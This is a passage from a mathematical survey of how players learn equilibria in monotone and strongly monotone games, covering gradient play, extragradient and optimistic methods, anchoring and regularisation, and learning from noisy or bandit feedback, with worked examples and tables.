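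For games with a potential, the guarantee requires smaller steps than necessary. In the two-firm market, L = 3, so the guarantee covers only steps below 2/9. But a step of size h multiplies a deviation along (1, −1) by 1 − h and a deviation along (1, 1) by 1 − 3h, so any step below 2/3 works. With h = 1/2, the distance to the equilibrium halves with each step. The test game needs smaller steps because its slopes rotate, so a large step carries the players past the curve they would follow in continuous time.

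The constants μ and L describe the whole game, and a single player may know neither. Players can avoid this problem by shrinking their steps, for example h = 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The steps eventually fall into the safe range, and their sum is infinite, so the players can still cover any distance, but convergence is slow. In the test game, the distance to the equilibrium first grows sixfold, then falls roughly in proportion to one over the number of steps. Reducing it by a factor of 1,000 takes about 77,000 steps instead of 132.

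Both proofs compare F(x) only with F(x*), so they also work under a weaker condition, which Tatarenko, Shi and Nedić (2018), in *Geometric Convergence of Gradient Play Algorithms for Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking*, call restricted strong monotonicity. It requires ⟨F(x) − F(x*), x − x*⟩ to be at least a positive constant times |x − x*|² for every x. One example is a single player with cost x² − 3 cos x. Here F(x) = 2x + 3 sin x, which decreases as x passes π, so F is not monotone. But xF(x) is always at least 1.3x², so gradient play still leads to the minimum at 0.

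### Best responses

Players might instead move straight to their best replies. In the test game (3, −3), player 1's best reply to y is −3y and player 2's best reply to x is 3x. If both move at once, (1, 0) leads to (0, 3), then to (−9, 0), then to (0, −27). The distance from the equilibrium triples each round, although the game is strongly monotone and gradient play with h = 0.1 converges. If the players take turns, the distance grows ninefold each time both have moved. For example, if y = 1, player 1 moves to −3 and player 2 then moves to −9.

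The last row of the table shows the same result. In this game a gradient step with h = 1 takes each player exactly to their best reply, as a step of 1/2 did in the two-firm market. Players who move only a tenth of the way towards their best replies are therefore doing gradient play with h = 0.1, and they converge. So whether players reach an equilibrium depends on how they adjust as well as on the game.

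A potential helps players who best-respond reach the equilibrium only if they take turns. Parise and Ozdaglar give an example with four players in a complete network, where each player's best response is to contribute 1 minus half of the others' total. The game is strongly monotone with constant 1/2, and everyone contributes 0.4 at equilibrium. If all four start at zero and respond simultaneously, they all jump to 1. The others' total is then 3, so they all drop back to zero, and the cycle repeats. If they take turns, the first contributes 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/4 and the fourth 1/8, and later rounds bring them to 0.4, because each move lowers the potential, which has a single minimum.

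The same authors then change one player's preferred contribution to 1 plus 1.5 times the others' total. The constant is still 1/2, but the game no longer has a potential. In their simulations, the players oscillate whether they move simultaneously or in turn.

If the matrix Υ from the previous section is a P-matrix, best responses converge whether players reply simultaneously or in turn. When each player j's action differs by d_j between two profiles, player i's best reply differs by at most the sum of (β_ij/α_i)d_j over the other players. Because Υ is a P-matrix, the eigenvalues of the matrix of ratios β_ij/α_i all have absolute value below 1, so repeated replies shrink any difference to zero. In the test game this condition is |bc| < 1. Two rounds of simultaneous replies multiply each action by bc, which is 1/4 in the two-firm market and −9 in the game (3, −3).

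Strong monotonicity is enough for convergence to the equilibrium if the players move continuously towards their best replies instead of jumping to them. Parise and Ozdaglar prove this for costs that are quadratic in the player's own action, with a coupling term that is linear in it. The proof tracks the total amount that the players could save if each switched alone to a best reply, which is zero only at an equilibrium. This amount falls at a rate of at least μ times the squared distance between the current profile and the best replies to it.

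### Players who learn at different speeds

So far all players have moved at the same speed. Suppose instead that player i moves at a fixed speed r_i, so that the velocity of x_i is −r_i∇ᵢf_i(x). The ordinary distance to the equilibrium may then grow for a while. It is better to divide each player's share by their speed and follow

D = |x_1 − x*_1|²/r_1 + … + |x_N − x*_N|²/r_N.

When we differentiate D, the speeds cancel, and dD/dt is at most −2⟨F(x), x − x*⟩, as before. This is at most −2μ|x − x*|², which is at most −2μ r_min D, where r_min is the slowest player's speed. The players therefore converge for any fixed speeds, and the guaranteed rate depends on the slowest player.

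In discrete time, let player i use their own constant step h_i and put h_i in place of r_i in D. One round then changes D by at most

−(2μ − h_max L²) |x − x*|²,

where h_max is the largest step that anyone uses. So the players need not agree on a step size: it is enough that each keeps their own step below 2μ/L².

That condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the game (3, −3), with steps no larger than 1, the players converge exactly when 1/h_1 + 1/h_2 > 10. If both use 0.2, the sum is 10 and they circle the equilibrium. A small step by one player can make up for a large step by the other. If player 2 plays a best reply every round (h_2 = 1), they still converge as long as player 1's step is below 1/9.

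Rosen's 1965 paper on uniqueness already included learning, modeled by a system of differential equations that describes how fast each player changes strategy. Rosen proved that the system converges to the unique equilibrium of a strictly concave game from every starting point. Player i moves at a speed r_i, which is also the weight on that player's cost.

With separate feasible sets, the speeds do not have to match the weights. If some weights make a game strongly monotone, we can multiply each player's term of D by that player's weight, and the proof then works for any fixed speeds. The test game (5, 0) needs such weights. If play starts at (1, −1) with equal speeds, player 1 first moves away from the equilibrium, with x rising from 1 to about 2.25, and then moves toward 0. The unweighted distance to the equilibrium grows at first, but x² + 13y² falls the whole time.

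With a shared constraint, the speeds also determine where the players end up. In the resource game from the second section, two players share one unit. Suppose player 1 moves twice as fast as player 2 and an outside authority projects the joint profile back onto the feasible triangle. Once the players have used up the resource, they slide along the edge x + y = 1 until 2(1 − x) = 1 − y, at the split (2/3, 1/3). This is the normalised equilibrium for weights of 2 to 1, so the faster learner gets the larger share.

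### A unique equilibrium that players leave

The circle of three players from the previous section has (0, 0, 0) as its only equilibrium. For coupling strength k = 3, the eigenvalues of J are 4 and −0.5 ± 2.6i. Deviations in which all three actions are equal shrink as e^(−4t). Every other deviation has a part that rotates and grows as e^(t/2), doubling in size about every 1.4 units of time. The players therefore reach the equilibrium only if they start with exactly equal actions.

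Smaller steps do not help. A step of size h multiplies the squared length of the growing part by (1 + h/2)² + 6.75h², which is above 1 for every positive h. With h = 0.1, that part grows by about 8% per step.

The limits on the actions stop the growth, but the players still do not settle. Any profile where they settled would be an equilibrium, and the game has no other equilibrium. With best responses, the players cycle through six corners of the cube: (1, −1, 1), (−1, −1, 1), (−1, 1, 1), (−1, 1, −1), (1, 1, −1), (1, −1, −1) and back to the start.

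J is a P-matrix here, which was enough for uniqueness because uniqueness requires only one player's slope to change in the same direction as their action. Gradient play combines the effects of all the players, so one player's move toward the equilibrium can be too small to outweigh the others' moves away from it.

The instability depends on the influence being one-way. Parise and Ozdaglar study networks in which influence is symmetric, each player chooses one number and the actions are substitutes. They prove that an equilibrium is locally stable under continuous best responses if J is a P-matrix there and every action at a limit has a non-zero slope. Here the eigenvalues of J are real, so the dynamics do not rotate, and the P-matrix property makes them positive.

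Different speeds can also stabilize the circle. With k = 3, the equilibrium is stable when the sum of the three speeds times the sum of their reciprocals exceeds 28. Equal speeds give 9. If two players move at speed 1, the equilibrium is stable when the third moves at speed 12 but not at speed 11. The speeds here determine whether the players reach the equilibrium, while in a strongly monotone game they affect only how long the players take to reach it.

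If every equilibrium of a game is locally stable, the game has only one equilibrium. *The relationship between stability and uniqueness in models* proves that, conversely, a unique equilibrium is locally stable in games where each player's payoff depends only on their own action and the sum of all actions, and where, near equilibrium, no player responds to an increase by others with a decrease. The circle is not in this class, because each player responds to one particular player, and does so by moving in the opposite direction.

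The circle is not a rare exception. *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games* (Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry, 2018) shows that gradient learners avoid a non-negligible subset of local Nash equilibria. So even where no player can gain by a small change in their own strategy, gradient learners may almost never reach that point.

### How fast can any method be?

Even in strongly monotone games, gradient play converges slowly when L is much larger than μ. With the best step size, the squared distance to the equilibrium after k steps is at most e^(−kμ²/L²) times its initial value, so the number of steps needed grows with (L/μ)². In the game (3, −3), (L/μ)² is 10. In the game (100, −100), it is about 10,000, and the players need roughly 138,000 steps to cut the distance by a factor of 1,000.

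Players must limit their step size because they use the slopes at the current profile. If they could use the slopes at the profile they were about to reach, they could take steps of any size, and Sakos proves that their distance to the equilibrium would fall by a factor of at least 1 + hμ per step for every h > 0. But finding that profile means solving another VI at each step. Two methods that need less computation estimate the future slopes. The extragradient method takes a trial step first, and the optimistic method extrapolates from the previous round.

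Huang and Zhang (2021), in *A Unifying Framework of Accelerated First-Order Approach to Strongly Monotone Variational Inequalities*, prove that both methods need a number of steps proportional to L/μ rather than (L/μ)². The table shows how many steps are enough, under these guarantees, to cut the distance to the equilibrium by a factor of 1,000.

| Method | Step size | Game (3, −3) | Game (100, −100) |
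|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient play | μ/L² | 132 | about 138,000 |
| Extragradient | 1/(4L) | 168 | about 5,500 |
| Optimistic | 1/(2L) | 53 | about 1,460 |

The extragradient method evaluates every player's slope twice per step, so it needs twice as many evaluations as the number shown. When L/μ is small, its guarantee is worse than that of plain gradient play. Its guarantee is better only when the players' effects on one another are large compared with μ.

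Tatarenko and colleagues describe another method that takes a number of steps proportional to L/μ, and adapt it to players who know only their neighbours' actions. Its guarantee applies to a weighted average of the profiles, not to the last iterate.

No method that relies only on gradients can do better than this in general. Huang and Zhang take the lower bound from a result on two-player saddle-point problems, for which the worst case needs a number of steps of at least the order of

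√(L_x/μ_x + L_xy²/(μ_xμ_y) + L_y/μ_y).

Here L_x and μ_x are the largest and smallest curvatures of player 1's cost in their own action, L_y and μ_y are the same for player 2, and L_xy measures how strongly each player's action affects the slope of the other's cost. For the game (100, −100), the expression equals √(1 + 100² + 1), or about 100, and nearly all of it comes from the coupling L_xy. When all three L's are equal and both μ's are equal, the expression is of order L/μ, so the extragradient and optimistic methods are optimal up to a constant factor.

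The lower bound for minimising a single strongly convex function is only of order √(L/μ), and a method that Yurii Nesterov developed from his 1983 work on momentum attains it. With L/μ = 100, the bound is of order 10 instead of 100. Finding the equilibrium of a game with a strongly convex potential is such a minimisation problem, so the players can reach the faster rate by adding momentum to their own gradient steps.

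## What goes wrong when a game is monotone but not strongly so?

If we remove each player's own quadratic term from the test game (3, −3), player 1's cost becomes 3xy and player 2's becomes −3xy, so the game is zero-sum. The pseudo-gradient is F = (3y, −3x), and (0, 0) is still the only equilibrium. The game Jacobian J has rows (0, 3) and (−3, 0), so its symmetric part S is zero. The game is therefore monotone but not strongly monotone, and the convergence proof in the last section no longer applies.

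In continuous time the players move with velocity (−3y, 3x), which is always perpendicular to the line joining them to the equilibrium. They therefore circle it forever at a constant distance, turning as fast as in the game (3, −3). In discrete time they spiral outward, because each step follows a tangent to the circle. A step of size h from (1, 0) leads to (1, 3h), and in general each step multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by 1 + 9h². With h = 0.1, the distance doubles about every 16 steps.

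Smaller steps slow the outward spiral but don't reverse it. The shrinking steps 1, 1/2, 1/3, … reach the equilibrium of the game (3, −3), but in this game they leave the players circling about 26 times as far from equilibrium as they started. If both actions must lie between −1 and 1, these limits stop the spiral from growing, and the players keep circling at a distance of about 1.

### Finite games are never strictly monotone

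This behaviour is normal in finite games, where each player has finitely many actions and may randomise over them. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails, and player 1 pays 1 if the coins match and receives 1 if they differ. If the players show heads with probabilities 1/2 + x and 1/2 + y, player 1's expected cost is 4xy. This is the circling game with 4 in place of 3 and (x, y) restricted to a square.

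In any finite game, a player's expected cost is the average of the costs of that player's actions, weighted by their probabilities. The gradient with respect to those probabilities is therefore the list of the actions' costs, which depends only on the other players' strategies. If the strategy profiles x and y differ only in player 1's strategy, player 1's gradient is the same at both. The other players' gradients may differ, but their strategies do not. Every player's term in the inner product ⟨F(x) − F(y), x − y⟩ is therefore zero, so no finite game is strictly monotone. Rosen's weights don't change this, because they only multiply each player's term by a constant.

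In a finite game, no player's slopes depend on their own strategy, so the diagonal entries of J are all zero, and so are those of S. The eigenvalues of S add up to the sum of its diagonal entries, which is zero, so if none of them is negative, they are all zero. The same argument works if we consider only displacements that keep each player's probabilities adding up to 1. For those displacements, a finite game therefore either has S = 0 everywhere or is not monotone.

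With two players, the monotone finite games are essentially the zero-sum games. Hwang and Rey-Bellet (2011), in *Decompositions of two player games*, proved that a game whose inner product is always zero must be zero-sum, apart from amounts that a player receives or pays whatever they do. Hynd (2022), in *Evolution of mixed strategies in monotone games*, gives a short proof of the converse, which also covers continuous games with convex costs. Take two profiles x and y, and let each player's cost lie above its tangents, as in the second section. Adding the tangent inequalities shows that the inner product is at least

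Σ [f_j(x) + f_j(y) − f_j(x_j, y₋ⱼ) − f_j(y_j, x₋ⱼ)],

where the sum runs over the players. In a two-player zero-sum game the players' costs cancel at each of the four profiles, so the sum is zero.

A game can be strictly monotone when a single large population plays against itself, because the same vector x then describes both a player's strategy and the opponents'. Hwang and Rey-Bellet split the payoffs of rock-paper-scissors into a symmetric part and a rotating part. If a win is worth b and a loss −a, only the symmetric part affects the inner product in the monotonicity condition, which equals (b − a)/2 times the squared distance between the two strategies being compared. With b = 2 and a = 1, the population game is strongly monotone with constant 1/2.

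### Cycling under other learning rules

Players in a finite game often learn by rules other than gradient play. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) studies a large family of such rules in continuous time. Each player keeps a running total of the loss each action would have incurred so far, and plays the mixture that minimises the expected total plus a convex penalty. The penalty keeps the player from jumping to a single action. Different penalties give different familiar rules, including multiplicative weights, which raises the probability of actions that have done well.

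They proved that in a zero-sum game with an equilibrium that uses every action, almost every path comes back arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. This property is called Poincaré recurrence. The proof combines two facts:

- The motion preserves volume in the space of running totals, so a ball of starting points can never shrink to a single point. This again follows from the fact that a player's slopes do not depend on their own strategy.
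- One quantity stays constant along each path, which keeps the path from escaping. In the circling game this quantity is x² + y².

The result holds even if the players use different penalties, and it extends to networks in which each pair of neighbours plays a zero-sum game. If every equilibrium leaves some actions unused, the players gradually drop those actions and then cycle among the rest. They converge only if the game has a single equilibrium and no player randomises in it.

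These players also have low regret, meaning that no fixed action would have done much better on average than what they played. Their regret falls in proportion to 1/t whatever the others do. Low regret therefore doesn't show that play is settling down. In discrete time the conserved quantity grows slowly even in games this simple, as *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (2019) notes, so the players drift outwards as they do in the circling game.

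### Averages

The average position over one full circle is its centre, so the players' average action can converge even though their actions do not. Suppose X is bounded, with no two profiles further than D apart, and |F| is never above G. For gradient play with step size h and any feasible profile x,

|z_{t+1} − x|² ≤ |z_t − x|² − 2h⟨F(z_t), z_t − x⟩ + h²G².

When we add these inequalities over T steps, the distances cancel except for the first and the last. Monotonicity lets us replace F(z_t) by F(x), and the average profile z̄ then satisfies

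⟨F(x), z̄ − x⟩ ≤ D²/(2hT) + hG²/2.

The largest value of the left side over all x, called the gap, measures error. For a continuous monotone F, it is zero only at an equilibrium. With step size h = D/(G√T), the bound becomes DG/√T, so the error of the average falls as 1/√T. Hynd proves that the average also converges to an equilibrium in continuous time, and gives an example showing why the path itself need not.

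This is enough for an analyst who only wants to compute an equilibrium. But the players keep moving and their costs keep changing, so to describe where they end up we need the last iterate, the profile they are currently playing.

### Looking one step ahead

The extragradient and optimistic methods from the last section also stop the outward spiral. An extragradient step, which G. M. Korpelevich published in 1976, starts from the current profile z but uses the slopes at the trial point w:

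w = P(z − hF(z)), then z⁺ = P(z − hF(w)).

In the circling game with h = 0.2, the trial step from (1, 0) leads to (1, 0.6), where F = (1.8, −3). The actual step therefore goes from (1, 0) to (0.64, 0.6), which is closer to the equilibrium. In general, each step multiplies the squared distance to the equilibrium by (1 − 9h²)² + 9h², which is below 1 for every h below 1/3.

The optimistic method, which L. D. Popov published in 1980, finds the trial point with the slopes from the previous one:

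w_k = P(z_k − hF(w_{k−1})), then z_{k+1} = P(z_k − hF(w_k)).

Each round computes only one new value, F(w_k). The table shows the factor by which each method multiplies the squared distance per step in the circling game. For the optimistic method, this is the long-run factor.

| Step size h | Gradient play | Extragradient | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.09 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 0.15 | 1.20 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
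| 0.2 | 1.36 | 0.77 | 1.12 |

The optimistic method does better at the smaller step sizes but fails at h = 0.2, because past gradients predict the next ones poorly when the players change direction quickly. In this game it needs h below about 0.19.

Looking ahead also improves the averages. Sakos shows that if the players use the extragradient method with h = 1/L and average the trial points, the term hG²/2 disappears from the bound above, leaving LD²/(2T). The gap therefore falls as 1/T, a result due to Arkadi Nemirovski. According to *Accelerated and Stable Convergence with Anchored Generalized Optimistic Method* (Sohrabi, You and colleagues, 2026), this rate matches a lower bound, so no gradient method can improve on it in general.

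### Why the last iterate is slower

In the circling game the last iterate converges at a geometric rate that depends on how strongly the players affect each other. If we replace 3 by a number b, an extragradient step multiplies the squared distance to the equilibrium by about 1 − b²h², which is close to 1 when b is small. With h = 0.1 and a starting distance of 1, |F| is still about 0.61 after 100 steps with b = 1, and about 0.061 after 10,000 steps with b = 0.1. So for each number of steps T there is a game in which |F| is still of order 1/√T. The players cannot avoid this by taking larger steps, because other games with the same Lipschitz constant L rotate faster.

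Cai, Oikonomou and Zheng proved in *Tight Last-Iterate Convergence of the Extragradient and the Optimistic Gradient Descent-Ascent Algorithm* (2022) that the last iterate of both methods has a gap of order 1/√T on any bounded convex feasible set, and that this rate is tight in the worst case. Gorbunov, Taylor and Gidel obtained the corresponding rate for |F| under the optimistic method in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Optimistic Gradient Method for Monotone Variational Inequalities* (2022). Unlike earlier proofs, theirs does not require J to change smoothly, and they found it with a computer's help. The last iterate of these methods therefore converges more slowly than their average, as *Extragradient Method* (2021) points out.

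### Adding a cost that pulls players back

Another remedy, Tikhonov regularisation, changes the game by adding the cost (ε/2)|x_i − a_i|² for each player, where the anchor a is a fixed profile. The pseudo-gradient becomes F(x) + ε(x − a). As with rock-paper-scissors in the third section, the added cost makes the game strongly monotone, so gradient play reaches the new game's single equilibrium, x_ε.

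The drawback is that x_ε is usually not an equilibrium of the original game. In the circling game with the anchor at (1, 0), it lies at a distance of ε/√(9 + ε²) from the true equilibrium. A smaller ε reduces this bias but slows convergence:

| ε | Distance from x_ε to the true equilibrium | Steps to get 1,000 times closer to x_ε |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.71 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 0.10 | 1,389 |
| 0.03 | 0.01 | about 138,000 |

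The step counts are for gradient play with the step size recommended in the last section. Making the result ten times more accurate takes about a hundred times as many steps. The same holds for monotone games in general, because the bias in |F| is proportional to ε and the number of steps grows with (L/ε)².

At the changed equilibrium, no player can lower the sum of their original cost and the added cost, so deviating can reduce a player's original cost by at most the increase in the added cost. For the quadratic cost, this is at most ε/2 times the squared distance from the player's anchor to their furthest action. In a finite game we can instead add τ times the sum of p ln p over the player's probabilities p, which is lowest when all actions are equally likely. This makes the game strongly monotone with constant at least τ, and a player with m actions can gain at most τ ln m by deviating.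 In rock-paper-scissors this entropy cost causes no bias, because the original equilibrium is uniform.

If the original game has several equilibria, regularisation also selects one. Let x* be any of them. Combining the VI at x* with the one at x_ε gives

⟨x_ε − a, x* − x_ε⟩ ≥ 0,

so x_ε is never further from the anchor than x* is. As ε shrinks, x_ε approaches the equilibrium nearest the anchor. In the test game with b = c = −1, where every point with x = y is an equilibrium, the anchor (2, 0) and ε = 0.1 give about (1.05, 0.95), and the limit is (1, 1). Krishnan K.S., Le Cadre and Bušić (2026), in *Learning Equilibria in Coordination Games via Minorization-Maximization*, use this kind of selection in games where players share a common benefit but misjudge their own rewards.

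### Shrinking the added cost

To remove the bias, the players can reduce ε as they learn. Let ε_t be its value at step t and h_t the step size. If h_t is small compared with ε_t/L², each step reduces the distance to the current x_ε by a fraction of about h_tε_t. When ε falls to ε′, x_ε also moves, by at most (ε − ε′)/ε′ times the distance from a to x*, which follows from the bound d/μ in the third section.

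Suppose ε_t and h_t both fall as 1/t^q. At each step the target moves by an amount of order 1/t, and the players close a fraction of order 1/t^(2q) of their distance to it. Their lag behind the target is the ratio of the two, which is of order t^(2q − 1). It goes to zero only if q is below 1/2, so the players must reduce ε slowly. The bias is of order 1/t^q, so the lag and the bias balance at q = 1/3, which makes |F| fall as 1/t^(1/3).

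A more careful proof gives a better rate. If the anchor is the starting profile z_0, the step without constraints is

z_{t+1} = z_t − h_tF(z_t) + β_t(z_0 − z_t), where β_t = h_tε_t.

This method is called anchored gradient play. Ernest Ryu, Kun Yuan and Wotao Yin proved in 2019 that |F| falls at any rate slower than 1/√t under it, but left open whether it reaches 1/√t. Surina, Suggala and colleagues (2026), in *An Improved Last-Iterate Convergence Rate for Anchored Gradient Descent Ascent*, proved that it does, with h_t = 1/(L√(t + γ)) and β_t = γ/(t + γ) for any γ ≥ 2. An AI system at Google DeepMind found the proof and wrote it in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. In the same month, Cai and Zheng (2026) extended the result to constrained problems in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Anchored Gradient Descent*.

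The proof tracks the lengths of successive steps instead of the distance to x_ε, which avoids the loss in the rough calculation above. These lengths fall as 1/t, and the update rule then gives a bound on |F|. In the circling game with γ = 2, the distance to the equilibrium after t steps is about 2/√t times the initial distance, or about 20% of it after 100 steps and 2% after 10,000. Extragradient is much faster in this game, but its guarantee over all monotone games is also of order 1/√t.

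### Moving the anchor

The players can also keep ε fixed and move the anchor. An anchor at an equilibrium causes no bias, because the added cost is zero there, so an anchor near an equilibrium causes little. In *Adaptively Perturbed Mirror Descent for Learning in Games*, Abe, Ariu and colleagues (2023) therefore let the players learn for a fixed number of rounds, reset the anchor to their current profile, and repeat.

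In the circling game, adding the cost with ε = 1 restores the quadratic terms that we removed at the start. Between resets, the players are therefore playing the game (3, −3) with a shifted equilibrium, and they converge to it at the rate we found in the last section. This equilibrium is √10 times closer to (0, 0) than the anchor is, so six resets bring the players a thousand times closer if they converge fully each time.

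For monotone games in general, Abe, Ariu and colleagues proved that the gap at the last iterate falls as ln T/√T when the players observe exact gradients. Abe, Sakamoto and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Perturbed Gradient Ascent for Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, improved this to about 1/T by changing the anchor. After k − 1 resets, their anchor is a weighted average of the latest profile, with weight k, and the first one, with weight 1. With noisy gradients the guarantees are much weaker, about 1/T^(1/10) for the first method and 1/T^(1/7) for the second. In tests on Kuhn poker, a simplified form of the game, *On the Power of Perturbation under Sampling in Solving Extensive-Form Games* (2025) found that resets brought both the last iterate and the average closer to equilibrium.

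### Combining the two remedies

Looking ahead and anchoring each give a rate of 1/√T for the last iterate, and together they give 1/T. TaeHo Yoon and Ernest Ryu proved the 1/T rate in 2021 for an anchored extragradient method, and also proved that no gradient-based method can achieve a better rate over all monotone games with Lipschitz constant L. The table gives the guaranteed rate for |F| at the last iterate. With constraints, the same rates hold for the tangent residual, which is the length of F after removing as much of it as the constraints can cancel.

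| Method | Slopes computed per step | Rate for the last iterate |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient play | 1 | none |
| Extragradient | 2 | 1/√T |
| Optimistic | 1 | 1/√T |
| Anchored gradient play | 1 | 1/√T |
| Anchored extragradient | 2 | 1/T |
| Anchored optimistic | 1 | 1/T |

Sohrabi and colleagues give an anchored optimistic method that needs only one fixed step size η below about 0.29/L. With β_k = 2/(k + 6), its two updates are

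w_k = β_kz_0 + (1 − β_k)(z_k − ηF(w_{k−1})),

z_{k+1} = β_kz_0 + (1 − β_k)z_k − ηF(w_k).

When η is close to its upper limit, |F(z_k)| is guaranteed to be at most about 16L/(k + 6) times the initial distance to the equilibrium. The paper compares anchoring to weight decay, a standard way to keep a neural network's parameters small, but anchoring pulls towards the starting point and fades over time. A pull that did not fade would leave a permanent bias.

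*Accelerated Algorithms for Stochastic Monotone Inclusions with Fixed Queries* (2026) describes recent work that gives these methods a common explanation by deriving anchored versions of gradient play, extragradient and the optimistic method from a Tikhonov-regularised F.

### Co-coercive games

Some games that are not strongly monotone need no remedy. A game is co-coercive with constant λ > 0 if, for all profiles x and y,

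⟨F(x) − F(y), x − y⟩ ≥ λ|F(x) − F(y)|².

Every co-coercive game is monotone, and a strongly monotone game with Lipschitz constant L is co-coercive with λ = μ/L². The circling game is not co-coercive, because the left side of the co-coercivity inequality is always zero and the right side is not. When F is linear, a monotone game is co-coercive exactly when every displacement v with Sv = 0 also has Jv = 0, so F can rotate only in directions where S also produces contraction.

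*Last-Iterate Guarantees for Learning in Co-coercive Games* (Chandak, Tamizholi and Bambos, 2026) gives the test game with b = c = 1 as an example. Its F is (x + y, x + y), so every point with x + y = 0 is an equilibrium. The eigenvalues of S are 0 and 2, so the game is not strongly monotone, but it is co-coercive with λ = 1/2. Gradient play from (2, 0) with h = 1/2 reaches the equilibrium (1, −1) in one step. More generally, a game with a convex potential is co-coercive with λ = 1/L.

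To see why gradient play works in these games when there are no constraints, let x* be any equilibrium. Then

|z_{t+1} − x*|² = |z_t − x*|² − 2h⟨F(z_t), z_t − x*⟩ + h²|F(z_t)|² ≤ |z_t − x*|² − h(2λ − h)|F(z_t)|².

For any h below 2λ, the distance to x* never grows, and it shrinks whenever F is not zero. Adding up these decreases shows that the sum of |F(z_t)|² over all steps is finite. Co-coercivity also means that |F| never increases from one step to the next, so with h = λ, |F| is at most |z_0 − x*|/(λ√T) after T steps. Extragradient has the same 1/√T rate but needs a trial step.

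Co-coercivity is almost useless for finite games. If a finite game is monotone, the inner product in the monotonicity condition is always zero, so the game can be co-coercive only if the differences between the costs of a player's actions never depend on what the other players do.

Chandak and colleagues study players who see their gradients with random errors, whose variance may grow with the size of the actions. Plain gradient play with steps that shrink as 1/t^(2/3) still converges to the set of equilibria with probability 1, and the expected value of |F|² falls at least as fast as ln t/t^(1/3). Earlier last-iterate results for co-coercive games assumed that the errors vanish near equilibrium.

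## How much must each player observe?

In gradient play, each player needs to know the slope of their own cost at the current profile. Real players often know less. A firm may have only a rough estimate of that slope or see only its own profit, and it may not know what its competitors are doing. In strongly monotone games, the players can still reach the equilibrium, but they need many more rounds.

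### Slopes with random errors

Suppose that in each round the players observe F(x) + ξ instead of F(x), where the error ξ has mean zero conditional on the past and its squared length has mean at most σ². Stochastic gradient play is gradient play that uses these noisy observations.

Let D_t be the average squared distance to the equilibrium after t rounds. The convergence proof for exact slopes still works, with two extra terms. One is an inner product with ξ, which averages zero, and the other is at most h²σ². So for a step size h,

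D_{t+1} ≤ (1 − 2hμ + h²L²) D_t + h²σ².

The pull towards the equilibrium weakens as the players get closer, but the noise term does not. The players therefore approach only until the two balance, at

D = hσ²/(2μ − hL²),

which is about hσ²/(2μ) for small steps. After that they hover around the equilibrium. In the test game (3, −3) this value is exact, and with σ = 1 it gives:

| Step size h | Typical (root-mean-square) distance while hovering | Rounds to halve a large initial distance |
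|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 13 |
| 0.01 | 0.073 | 72 |
| 0.001 | 0.022 | 696 |

To get the benefits of both large and small steps, the players can shrink their steps as they go. Let h_t = 2/(μ(t + t₀)) with t₀ at least 2L²/μ², so that every step is at most μ/L² and the factor in front of D_t is at most 1 − μh_t. By induction,

D_t ≤ C/(t + t₀), where C is the larger of t₀D_0 and 4σ²/μ².

A single player with cost x²/2 shows where the rate 1/t comes from. In this case F(x) = x, and with steps 1, 1/2, 1/3, ..., the player's position after t rounds is minus the average of the t errors. If the errors are independent, the average squared distance from the equilibrium is σ²/t. In general no method can converge faster than order 1/t, because finding the minimum from noisy slopes amounts to estimating a mean.

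### Noise that never fades

Many learners keep their step size fixed because shrinking steps eventually make learning very slow. *Multi-Agent Learning Under Uncertainty* (Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, 2025) examines where such players spend their time. It starts in continuous time, where random noise of strength σ disturbs each player's motion, and compares two games.

In the first game the costs are x²/2 and y²/2. The average squared distance to the equilibrium settles at σ², and the long-run positions are normally distributed around the equilibrium.

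In the second game the costs are xy and −xy, so without noise the players circle the equilibrium at a constant distance. A random kick is as likely to point inwards as outwards, but its sideways part always increases the distance, so the average squared distance grows by 2σ² per unit of time. The players do eventually come closer than their starting distance, but the average time this takes is infinite.

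The same contrast holds more generally. In strongly monotone games with a fixed step size, the players spend at least a fraction 1 − r₀²/r² of all rounds within distance r of the equilibrium, for any r larger than a radius r₀ that is proportional to the square root of the step size. This requires an interior equilibrium and errors that are spread out enough. In the game (3, −3) with h = 0.1 and σ = 1, the hovering distance of 0.32 can serve as r₀, so the players spend at least 90% of rounds within distance 1 of the equilibrium.

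In the opposite case, the inner product ⟨F(x) − F(y), x − y⟩ is always zero, as in every monotone finite game. If actions have no limits, the players' average distance from the equilibrium grows without bound. In a simulation on a square, the players drifted to its edges. Many monotone games combine the two cases, with a pull towards equilibrium in some directions and none in others. Lotidis and colleagues expect players to wander in the directions without a pull but have not proved it.

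### Rare large errors and errors with memory

The rate 1/t relies on the assumptions that the errors have finite variance and that past errors do not help predict the next one. *Heavy-Tailed and Long-Range Dependent Noise in Stochastic Approximation* (Chandak, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) drops each assumption in turn, for players whose actions are unrestricted and whose steps shrink in proportion to 1/t.

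Heavy-tailed errors are usually small but occasionally very large, as in financial markets, and their variance is infinite. Suppose the errors are independent and the average of |ξ|^p is finite for some p between 1 and 2. The average of |x_t − x*|^p then falls as 1/t^(p − 1), so the average distance falls at least as fast as 1/t^((p − 1)/p).

Errors with long memory stay correlated over long periods, as in network traffic. If the correlation between errors k rounds apart falls as 1/k^θ, with θ between 0 and 1, the average squared distance falls as 1/t^θ.

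The standard proof fails in both cases. With heavy tails the term h²σ² is infinite, and with long memory the inner product with ξ no longer averages zero. The new proof tracks a weighted average of all past errors, which is better behaved than any single error. The player with cost x²/2 again shows why these rates are natural, because that player's distance is the size of an average of t errors, and such averages shrink at exactly these rates.

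### Estimating a slope from one payoff

A firm that sees the market price can calculate its profit, but to find the slope of its profit it must also know how much one more unit of output would lower the price. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2021) point out in *Doubly Optimal No-Regret Online Learning in Strongly Monotone Games with Bandit Feedback* that firms often do not know this. Feedback limited to a player's own payoffs is called bandit feedback, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine.

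A player can still estimate the slope by experimenting. In the method of Bravo, Leslie and Mertikopoulos (2018), in *Bandit Learning in Concave N-Person Games*, each player repeats these steps:

1. Start from a base action x_i and choose a small radius δ.
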